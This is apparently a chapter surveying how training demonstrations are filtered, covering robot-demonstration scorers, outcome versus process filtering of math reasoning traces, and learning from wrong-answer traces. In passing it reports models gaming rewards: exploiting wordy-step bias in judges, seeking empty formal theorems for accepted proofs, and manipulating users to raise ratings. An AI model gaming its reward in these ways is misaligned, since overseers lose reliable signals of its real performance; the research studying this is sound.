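In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven scorers by planting known defects in 40% of a set of demonstrations. A program, not a person, made the originals by moving an object to a goal in a simple simulator. Some defects disturbed otherwise correct movement with shaky actions, a fast tremor or a detour, or cut the recording off halfway. In a separate test, the defect was one wrong action at a crucial moment, with the gripper opening early and dropping the object before it reached the goal.

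A scorer called an isolation forest, which flags unusual combinations of action statistics, handled the disturbances well. It ranked clean demonstrations above defective ones 97% of the time, and the policy trained on its choices succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 55% without filtering and 72% with perfect filtering. Success rates varied a lot between training runs, however. The early release gave very different results:

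| Scorer | What it examines | Clean ranked above defective | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | Similarity to the closest other demonstrations, including where the arm went | 86% | 48.0% |
| Trajectory alignment | Agreement with the typical path | 76% | 37.3% |
| Isolation forest | Unusual action statistics | 54% | 35.3% |
| Length | Number of steps | 50% | 38.7% |
| Entropy | Spread of the actions | 47% | 30.7% |
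| Ensemble | Several action statistics combined | 29% | 32.0% |
| Smoothness | Spectral arc length of the speed | 24% | 27.3% |
| No filter | | | 36.0% |
| Perfect filter | | | 62.7% |

None of the scorers that used only actions produced a clear improvement. The smoothness scorer rated the defective demonstration higher about three times in four. Its policy had the lowest success rate, although with only three training runs per scorer, the drop below the unfiltered policy could be due to chance. Only the nearest-neighbor scorer clearly helped, and it closed less than half of the gap to perfect filtering. Trajectory alignment detected the defect nearly as well but barely improved the policy, so detecting defects well doesn't guarantee a better policy.

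The early release did more damage than the random disturbances because the disturbances tend to cancel out when a network averages over many demonstrations. But if the gripper opens while carrying the object in 40% of the demonstrations, the network learns that opening it at that point is normal.

Bedi chose the defects partly to expose scorers that ignore where the arm goes, so the failure of those scorers is not surprising in itself. The early-release demonstrations also didn't need a scorer to remove them. They drop the object partway, so an outcome filter that checks whether the object reached the goal would have caught them. In robomimic's human data, where every demonstration succeeds, the harmful differences are less obvious, and neither Bedi's planted defects nor the operators' skill labels show exactly what they are.

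Bassi also shows that a movement filter used without an outcome filter can favor failed attempts. Robomimic includes 3,900 machine-made attempts at the Can task, of which only 18% succeeded. All last exactly 150 steps, so length can't be used to tell successes from failures. TED ranked a successful attempt above a failed one only 38% of the time. It scored the movement as designed, but failed attempts often hovered near the can with small movements that a smooth curve follows easily, while successful ones needed larger movements to complete the grasp. In Bassi's training runs on the Can task, policies trained on attempts selected with TED succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for random sets of the same size. Bassi had to rebuild TED from its published description, and Kulkarni and colleagues never meant it for data that includes failures.

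Average jerk, an older and cruder measure, did better in these tests than SAL and TED, which were supposed to improve on it. It ranked experienced operators above beginners 90% of the time among demonstrations of similar length, and successful attempts above failed ones 71% of the time. Choosing demonstrations by jerk made no detectable difference to the first kind of network Bassi trained, but it significantly improved the second, a diffusion policy. So even when a measure identifies good demonstrations, engineers still need to test it on the network that will learn from them.

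## Math solutions with right answers and wrong working

A math solution can reach the right answer through wrong working. An outcome filter keeps such a solution because it only compares the final answer with the correct one, which a program can do. A judge can also check the working, since it is on the page, unlike the reasons behind a robot operator's movements.

### Two errors that cancel

One of the word problems that Uesato and colleagues gave their models concerns Sam, who wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20 over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. By how many crates does he miss his target? He sold 65, so he misses it by 55. A model's solution went like this:

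1. Start with 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18.
2. That is 120 − 55 = 65.
3. Sam sold only 65 crates, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55.

In line 2 the model appears to add up the four sales as 55 instead of 65, which leaves 65 crates unsold. In line 3 it treats those 65 unsold crates as the number sold and subtracts them from the target again. Either error alone would have given 65, but together they give the right answer, 55. If Sam's target had been 130 crates, the same two errors would still have given 55 instead of the correct 65.

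### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the form of outcome filtering that much later work on language models builds on. They adapted it from expert iteration, an older reinforcement learning method in which a model imitates the results of a slower, stronger search. Their loop has four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, and have it write reasoning and an answer for every problem in a large set.
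2. Keep the reasoning traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, reveal the answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep the trace if it reaches the answer, but remove the hint from the training text.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then repeat with the new model.

People wrote only the few worked examples, so nearly all the behavior the model copies is its own. Steps 2 and 4 are an instance of the policy update Russo analyzed. Step 3 adds problems for which the filter would otherwise have kept nothing, but it also trains the model to write as if it had derived an answer it was given.

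Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, it scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when they trained it to answer without reasoning. A model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-J scored only 10.7%, but this was still higher than its 5.8% without reasoning.

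The reasoning seems to have improved too. Crowdworkers compared traces from before and after training, on questions the model had answered correctly both times, and were 30% more likely to rank the later ones higher. But a model that guesses on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time, and the filter keeps whatever reasoning accompanied the guess. Some traces only asserted that the answer must have the property in the question and that the chosen option had it. When the researchers sampled more varied solutions, more of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the model's working became nonsense. They left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning.

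### The first direct comparison

Later in 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. In the most process-based version, they trained it to reproduce the human-written solutions that come with the problems. In the most outcome-based version, they started from five worked examples and ran STaR's loop without the hints.

They also trained two judges. The outcome-trained judge learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process-trained judge learned from people's labels to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. To choose annotators, the researchers tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake, and accepted 21. The annotators saw each problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt. After cleaning, the dataset had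 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, all to problems that the model trained on human solutions tended to get wrong.

At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a judge. They measured the share of the 1,319 test problems with a wrong final answer. They also measured trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, which counts only mistakes that an outcome filter misses. To estimate trace error, annotators graded 200 right-answer solutions per model.

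| Training | Selection at test time | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR's loop | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions, then STaR's loop | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| STaR's loop | Outcome-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
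| Human solutions | Process-trained judge | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions, then STaR's loop | Outcome-trained judge | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Solutions chosen by the outcome-trained judge | Outcome-trained judge | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then solutions chosen by the outcome-trained judge | Outcome-trained judge | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then steps chosen by the process-trained judge | Process-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

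The low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both annotators found an error, and the high end counts it if either did.

With majority voting, training with STaR's loop led to almost the same share of wrong answers as training on human solutions, 23.5% against 22.3%, but a much higher trace error, 19.8% against 11.4%. The pattern was similar when the outcome-trained judge selected the answer. In one solution with a right answer, the model trained with STaR's loop wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". Outcome feedback took far less work to collect, though, since it needed only a final number for each problem instead of a full written solution.

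This comparison changes the demonstrator as well as the feedback, since one model copied people and the other copied itself. When training began with human solutions, adding STaR's loop barely changed the trace error (11.4% to 12.1%, not statistically significant), and choosing further training data with either judge gave nearly the same results. Much of the process advantage may therefore have come from copying human working. The paper's summary obscures this by giving 12.4% as the lowest trace error for any model trained directly on final answers, although the results include 3.7% for a model that learned from human solutions first.

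The outcome-trained judge also judged process fairly well. Its verdicts agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other fields, because in math a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, while manipulating a user, for example, may raise the user's ratings.

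The trace errors are also uncertain because right-answer solutions are hard to grade. Annotators agreed on 87% of them, but most of these solutions are sound, so much of that agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.34. One published example of a trace error was a good solution that an annotator had marked wrong because of a blank line. Even the example of Sam's bread is debatable. A generous reader could suppose that the model worked out the shortfall of 55 without writing it down, used it to find that Sam sold 65, and then subtracted again to get back to 55. On that reading, the solution is roundabout but every line is true.

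### How often models get right answers by wrong working

For newer models, the estimated share of right answers with wrong working ranges from almost none on a standard set of problems to all on some olympiad problems. It also depends on how strict the graders are. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcome rewards. The models gave 117 right answers, but the graders found the reasoning fully sound in only 58 of them. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 right answers had sound reasoning.

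Fifty-six of the problems came from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that developers use for fine-tuning. Of the 52 solutions with right answers, 22 (42%) had unsound reasoning. (The paper's text gives the flawed share as 57.7%, but in its table that is the sound share.) If those solutions are typical of the collection, an outcome filter lets a lot of bad working into training data.

At the other extreme, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, answers and reasoning were almost always both right or both wrong for every model tested. It attributes this to math having so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one. When models had to choose the better of two responses, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique, which fits the trouble STaR had with five-choice questions. But the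 grader on MATH-500 was a model, and it may have accepted reasoning that Guo's graduate students would have marked wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also used a model, Claude, as grader and found flawed reasoning in 26% of the right answers from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

"Flawed" covers faults of very different seriousness. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted right answers with bad working from a model with four billion parameters into six types:

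| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused algebra | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
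| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A teacher might take off one point for the unchecked division and every point for canceling the sixes. Miracle steps are a particular problem for outcome filters because the model may remember the answer. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. They ruled out easy guessing as the main cause because there were too many possible answers. An outcome filter that uses well-known problems will therefore keep some solutions whose working didn't help produce the answer.

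Stronger models reach right answers by bad working less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that the small model had solved only with bad working. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers to these, four of them with bad working, while o4-mini gave 25, twelve of them with bad working. These rates are higher than on ordinary problems because the researchers picked the problems to provoke the fault. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks in the best and largest models. It cites Mahdavi and colleagues' earlier analysis of olympiad problems, in which only 12.5% of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 and none of those from DeepSeek-R1 had fully correct reasoning.

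### Choosing fine-tuning data by its steps

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used step-level judging on a much larger scale than Uesato's study. They trained a judge on 800,000 human labels of individual steps, and a model using it solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they found that process supervision clearly improved final answers as well.

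Few teams can pay for that many labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes cheaper methods such as Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish a solution several times from a given step and scores the step by how often the final answer is right. The score still depends on outcomes, so a wrong step can score well if the model usually recovers from it, and a sound step can score badly if the rest of the problem is hard.

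In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) tested the two filters on a model's own solutions, using fixed rules instead of a learned judge. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K problems, trained on the ones a filter kept, and repeated this for five rounds. The stricter filter kept a solution only if the answer was right, at least 80% of the arithmetic that a program could read was correct, no named quantity changed sharply without explanation, and counts of things were non-negative whole numbers.

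| What the filter kept | Solutions kept in round 1 | GSM8K after 5 rounds | MATH-500 after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | 80.5% | 45.5% |
| One random solution per problem | 7,473 | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| The model's most common answer | 47,561 | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Right answer | 46,836 | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Right answer and checked working | 30,983 | 91.0% | 51.2% |

With the outcome filter, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 86.6% in the third round and then slipped. With the stricter filter, accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, even though the first round used a third less data.

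Zhang calls the rejected third "exactly the lucky guesses", which is too strong. The check on named quantities can reject a sound solution that uses the word "total" for two different things. The filter would also probably keep the solution about Sam's bread, because the bad addition never appears as an equation and the two equations that do appear, 120 − 55 = 65 and 120 − 65 = 55, are correct. The gain may also have come from shorter answers. The tests cut off solutions at 2,048 tokens, and this kind of model tends to write at length, so if the filter happened to keep shorter solutions, it could have raised the score without improving the reasoning. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one training set and needs repeating.

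Learned judges have also helped choose training data. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on data chosen by its judge, which scores both single steps and whole trajectories, raised accuracy by an average of 12.1% and did better than fine-tuning on sets curated by human experts. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compared process and outcome filters for training a judge on model-written critiques of math solutions. The process filter kept 65,000 critiques whose verdict on every step matched the reference labels, and the outcome filter kept 128,000 whose final verdict was right. The smaller set produced a substantially better judge.

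A judge can help without being very accurate. In *Beyond Correctness*, dropping the half of the right-answer solutions that a step-level judge scored lowest removed 66% of the flawed ones, where dropping a random half would have removed about 50%. By simple arithmetic, the flawed share falls from 26% to about 18%, and the filter throws away some 44% of the sound solutions to achieve this. That price is bearable when a model can write more solutions cheaply, but much less so when people wrote them. (All these filters for solutions also discard traces with wrong answers, some of which can still teach.)

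### What step-level judges get wrong

Step-level judges tend to approve steps that only sound right. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this partly to their training labels. A solution that first goes wrong at step eight contributes seven correct steps before the first incorrect one, so even failed solutions train the judge to expect most steps to be correct. The judge then learns to reward steps that read fluently and look plausible on their own. This is a serious weakness when filtering out solutions that reach the right answer through wrong working, because their bad steps often look plausible.

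Judges also give higher scores to wordier steps. In *CoLD* (2025), researchers lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a model reword them, without changing the meaning or the logic, and the judges' scores went up. A model trained repeatedly on the solutions such a judge scores highest would probably grow wordier without reasoning any better. And judges may perform poorly on unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

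Rewarding only the steps can make the overall reasoning worse. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. When only steps were rewarded, the models wrote long chains that often contradicted themselves, and their reasoning scored 0.22 for validity on a sample of 45 questions. When a tenth of the reward depended on the final answer, validity rose to 0.60. Rewarding the right answer seems to have kept the reasoning coherent, which supports using both filters together. The harm from judging only steps should be smaller when demonstrations are filtered just once.

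Judges can also report faults that aren't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained to write proofs, which often have no final number to check, so a judge has to read the argument. The judge sometimes made this mistake, so the developers added a second check on whether the reported faults were real. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), rule-based programs that check answers can also reject a right answer because it is in an unexpected form.

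### Formal proof

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a model trained to judge steps is as easy to game as one trained to judge results, and that programs should do the checking where they can. In mathematics, programs can fully check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. A person or model states a theorem and writes a proof, and a small program checks that every inference follows from the rules of logic.

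*Step-Wise Formal Verification* gives a short example of formal reasoning, a proof that A implies (B implies A):

1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
3. A holds, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, by lines 2 and 3.

The last step of the proof applies the rule from line 4 again, this time to the assumption in line 1. A checker tests whether the justification given for each line is valid. If the justification given for line 3 had been line 2 instead, the checker would have rejected the whole proof, even though its conclusion is true.

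A finished proof therefore can't succeed by luck, as Sam's bread did. A proof counts as a success when the checker accepts it, and the checker accepts it only if every step is valid, so filtering by outcome and filtering by process keep the same finished proofs. The two filters can still differ on unfinished proofs, because an attempt may contain only valid steps and never reach the theorem.

The checker can't verify that the theorem matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 120 − 130 equals 0. Suppose Sam's target is 120 crates, and someone uses natural numbers to define how far off he was as 120 minus his sales. If Sam sells 130, Lean will accept a proof that he was off by 0, although he was off by 10. A theorem can also be true but empty, like any claim about all natural numbers below zero, since there are none. A model rewarded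 for accepted proofs would gain by finding such theorems. Someone who understands the original problem has to compare it with the formal version, and that person can misjudge whether the two mean the same thing.

Validity is also a low standard for a demonstration. A proof that checks 400 cases one by one is as valid as one that gives a general reason they all hold, but the second is probably better to imitate. Choosing between them still requires some kind of process filter.

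*LeanPRM* aims to bring some of Lean's reliability to proofs written in natural language, as most are. It uses Lean to label the steps of proofs, then trains a judge on those labels. The judge takes only natural language as input, so it can grade proofs that nobody has formalized, but its verdicts, unlike Lean's, are predictions and can be wrong.

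## Reasoning traces with wrong answers that still teach

Many reasoning traces with wrong answers are sound for most of their length, and several teams have found that models can learn from them. Other researchers have trained models on reasoning unrelated to the problem, sometimes with no loss of accuracy, which raises doubts about process filters too.

### A ten-step trace with one late slip

Suppose a sports club has $500. It orders 12 shirts at $14, 8 balls at $9 and 2 nets at $35, gets 10% off, pays $15 for delivery, and splits the remaining money between two teams. A model works out each team's share:

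1. Shirts: 12 × 14 = 168.
2. Balls: 8 × 9 = 72.
3. Nets: 2 × 35 = 70.
4. Shirts and balls: 168 + 72 = 240.
5. With the nets: 240 + 70 = 310.
6. Discount: 10% of 310 = 31.
7. After the discount: 310 − 31 = 279.
8. With delivery: 279 + 15 = 294.
9. Money left: 500 − 294 = 216.
10. Each team's share: 216 ÷ 2 = 108.

Step 9 should give 206, which makes the right answer $103. An outcome filter drops the whole trace. A step filter with loss masking masks step 9 and trains the model on the other nine steps. It keeps step 10 because halving the remaining money was correct, even though the amount was wrong. With a stricter judge, like the one Uesato and colleagues trained to check whether all the steps so far were correct, the filter would mask step 10 too.

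Outcome filters waste more sound work when traces are longer. If each step has a 3% chance of an error and any error makes the final answer wrong, 74% of ten-step traces end correctly, but only 5% of hundred-step traces do. In both cases 97% of the steps are sound. The waste is smaller in practice because models sometimes correct their errors.

### Wrong answers from a model, right answers from people

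In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma-2-27B model write 64 solutions to each problem in several training sets. They sorted these into one set of traces with right answers and another with wrong answers, keeping at most one of each per problem. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one of these sets or on human-written solutions. They did not mask the mistakes, so the models trained on wrong-answer traces were also trained to reproduce the errors.

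The tasks were GSM8K, the harder MATH set, short Python programs (MBPP), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 50, 42, 63 and 86 make 57 as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. Countdown comes without human solutions. The table gives each model's best test accuracy during training. The "before training" column gives the better of the model's two scores, one with no worked examples in the prompt and one with four.

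| Task | Model trained | Before training | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| MATH | Qwen 1.5B | 53% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 69% | 70% | 69% | 70% |
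| MBPP | Gemma 2B | | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama 8B | | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | 6% | | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | 16% | | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | 9% | | 18% | 34% |

Training on wrong-answer traces worked better than training on human solutions in seven of the nine comparisons. For Gemma 2B on MATH, the difference persisted over five training runs (18.3% against 16.2%). But the human solutions were a weak baseline, since on MATH and GSM8K, training the Gemma and Llama models on them improved little or not at all on putting four examples in the prompt. Using each model's best score also overstates some results. Averaged over all runs, Llama did slightly worse on MATH with wrong-answer traces (15%) than with human solutions (17%).

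That comparison changes both who wrote the traces and whether their answers are right. The last two columns are more useful to an engineer deciding whether to filter a model's traces, because the same model wrote both sets. Right-answer traces did better in every MBPP and Countdown comparison, by 16 to 20 points on Countdown. On GSM8K the two sets did about equally well, but the wrong-answer traces may have gained something from covering harder problems. They came from the 594 problems that Gemma-2-27B got wrong at least once, while the right-answer set was a random 594 of its 6,913 successes.

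So a model's wrong-answer traces can be worth training on, but they are usually worth less than its right-answer ones.

### Why the wrong-answer traces helped

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. At the start of training, Gemma 2B's loss was 0.86 on the human MATH solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces, so it predicted the traces better. To test this explanation, they had Gemma-2-27B reword the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. Training on the reworded solutions instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for Gemma 2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma 9B, which had reached 34% with right-answer traces.

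This criterion concerns the learner, as do those that Demo-SCORE and CUPID use for robots. It could justify rewording good human demonstrations instead of replacing them. But the rewording only slightly reduced the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 4.00 to 3.87, so something else about the new wording may have helped. Training Gemma 2B on its own wrong-answer traces, presumably the closest of all to its usual output, brought it to only 15%.

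How easily a model predicts a trace can also be a misleading guide to the trace's value for training. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 reached a much lower training loss than models trained on traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but did worse on reasoning tests. DeepSeek-R1's traces branched into new approaches more often. Removing the ones with the most branching improved results by an average of 3.6% on five benchmarks, which is evidence for filtering by process.

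The other explanation is that wrong-answer traces contain a lot of sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues hand-checked 20 of them from two teacher models and found only minor problems in 13. Of 20 right-answer traces, six had wrong reasoning. The samples are tiny, but one pair of traces shows how an outcome filter can go wrong.

The problem is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if the four must include English and at least one math course. In one trace, the solver correctly split the choices into those with both math courses, only algebra, and only geometry. Each case has three possibilities, for a total of nine, but the solver counted six in each of the last two cases and got 15. In the other trace, the solver counted the three choices with both math courses three times, ignored the rest, and got nine. An outcome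 filter keeps the second trace and drops the first.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

To test how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate, Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-27B to write solutions in which every step was wrong. One problem is to find how many lemons 4 gallons of lemonade take if 32 gallons take 24 lemons. The correct answer is 3, but the flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26.

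They trained Gemma 2B on mixtures of these solutions and right-answer traces. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. Training only on flawed traces therefore left the model worse than it was before training, when it scored 12% without any examples.

The model scored 19% after training on the ordinary wrong-answer traces, although their answers were just as wrong as those in the fully flawed set. Resemblance to the model's own text can't explain the gap, because the starting loss was almost the same for both sets (0.58 and 0.59). In this test, wrong answers lowered the model's score by about four points and wrong reasoning by about fifteen. But few real traces are as bad as the lemonade solution, so an ordinary trace that reaches the right answer by luck would probably do less harm.

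Reasoning traces can also do harm when every answer is right. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied traces that a model writes toward a known answer, as with STaR's hints. They varied only whether the model wrote its traces this way, keeping the model, problems and outcome filter the same. Training a strong reasoning model on its own answer-directed traces sharply lowered its accuracy. The damage came from the instruction to reason toward the answer, not from the answer being visible. An outcome filter can't catch such traces, but developers can identify them from a record of how the model produced each one.

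### OpenThoughts and the choice to keep every answer

In practice, an engineer usually has to decide whether to filter traces at all, rather than choose between those with right and wrong answers. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenThoughts* while building a public set of reasoning traces. They collected 63,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 in each of three fields, applied a filter, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. They compared each filter with a random selection of the same size and with training on all the answers. The scores are averages over tests in the same field.

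| Answers used | Math | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 31,600 | 64.8 | 25.1 | 48.8 |
| 31,600 that a model judged correct | 61.4 | 25.5 | 46.4 |
| 31,600 that agreed with the majority | 62.3 | 26.6 | 47.1 |
| All 63,200 | 65.6 | 27.4 | 51.9 |

Neither filter clearly helped, and in math both did worse than random selection, though differences of a point or so could be noise. Guha and colleagues therefore left answer filtering out when building their final set of 1.2 million examples. The model they trained on it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, a high-school math competition, and was the best of its size trained on public data.

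This is weak evidence against a good outcome filter, though, because neither filter used known correct answers. Both relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small model much weaker at math than DeepSeek-R1, to judge which answers were correct and which agreed with the majority, so they may have rejected good traces on hard problems. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the unit tests for a separate code filter, and that filter didn't improve results either.

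An earlier version of the dataset had stronger checks, including answer matching and unit tests, and the effect of filtering depended on model size. Filtering lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average from 62.1 to 64.5. *TREK* (2026) suggests the opposite pattern. It reports training small models only on verified traces, because unverified ones from a stronger model made training unstable, and predicts that near misses will affect larger models less. Engineers should probably test the filter on the model they intend to train.

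*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a bigger gain from keeping wrong answers. A model trained on all 1,000 traces in a set scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another competition. A model trained on only the 421 traces with right answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The AIME gap is only two of 30 problems, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. Still, the outcome filter mostly removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems, as expected from the arithmetic about hundred-step traces.

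Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that adding wrong-answer traces helped most clearly on kinds of problems that weren't in the training data. They attribute this to the traces' sound intermediate steps and to less overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones. On these problems, their method for using unfiltered traces improved results by 5.5% over right-answer traces alone.

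### Working that belongs to another problem

The most direct challenge to process filtering comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The demonstrator was A*, a standard search program, which recorded every square it considered before giving a path. One training set paired each maze with its own search record, while another kept the right path but used a search record from a different maze.

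On one type of maze, models trained on the path alone succeeded 10% of the time, those also trained on the maze's own record 80%, and those given a record swapped in from another maze 83%. On a second type, models trained with swapped records succeeded 89% of the time, against 56% for those trained with the maze's own. An outcome filter would keep every swapped example because all the paths are right, while a process filter would discard them all and lose whatever was helping the model.

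But the benefit seems to depend on the records being consistently irrelevant. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped records grew. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore working that never fits the problem, but makes more mistakes when the working fits only some of the time. Real reasoning data mix good and bad working, so they may be closer to the partly swapped set.

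In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a follow-up also co-authored by Kambhampati, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on artificial grade-school math problems whose working a program can check. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones too. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.

| Working in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
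|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First fifth scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% or so scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Here, a trace from another problem helped no more than having no trace. The 81.7% came mostly from short problems, which the model could solve without help from the trace. Scrambling the beginning of a trace did no harm if the scrambled part was short, even though none of the resulting traces passed the checker. The scrambled text still contained the names and numbers from the missing steps, so the model may have used those. This evidence suggests that an invalid trace can help with a hard problem, but only if it contains information about that problem.

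Fine-tuning experiments on language models support the same conclusion. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that deleting steps, reordering them, or replacing them with steps from other problems hurt performance much more than changing the content within steps. The swapped-maze results therefore give little reason to stop checking whether a language model's reasoning is coherent.

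### Flaws that accuracy scores miss

Nearly all these experiments measure whether the final answer is right, so they can't show that a model's reasoning is unharmed. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's medical reasoning before and after it learned from another model's traces. On 784 questions that the model answered correctly both times, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A doctor who read the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer would be worse off.

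Valmeekam and colleagues trained one of the maze models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct paths. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid search record fell from 81% to 43%.

Even a model trained only on valid traces can still reach right answers through invalid working. In tests by Puduppully and colleagues, 31.6% of such a model's right answers on the hardest problems came with invalid working. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare each one with the problem to find the fault.

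Other kinds of harm don't appear in a reasoning trace. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on long traces improved reasoning but made models less safe. They also found that low-quality solutions hurt performance across many kinds of task, while verified long traces helped. This is a reason for caution about dropping filters altogether.

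The demonstrators in these experiments were models or programs, not people. Human mistakes may do more harm if many people share them, like the repeated error in Bedi's robot simulation. One pupil's slip in subtraction might matter little, but thousands of solutions that add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators could teach a model to do the same.

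## Bugs that models inherit from human-written code

Coding models learn largely from programs that people have published on sites such as GitHub, and in learning to reproduce this code they also learn its bugs. Each program is a human demonstration, but unlike a reasoning trace or a recorded run by a coding agent, it rarely shows the author's failed attempts or the reasons for each choice.

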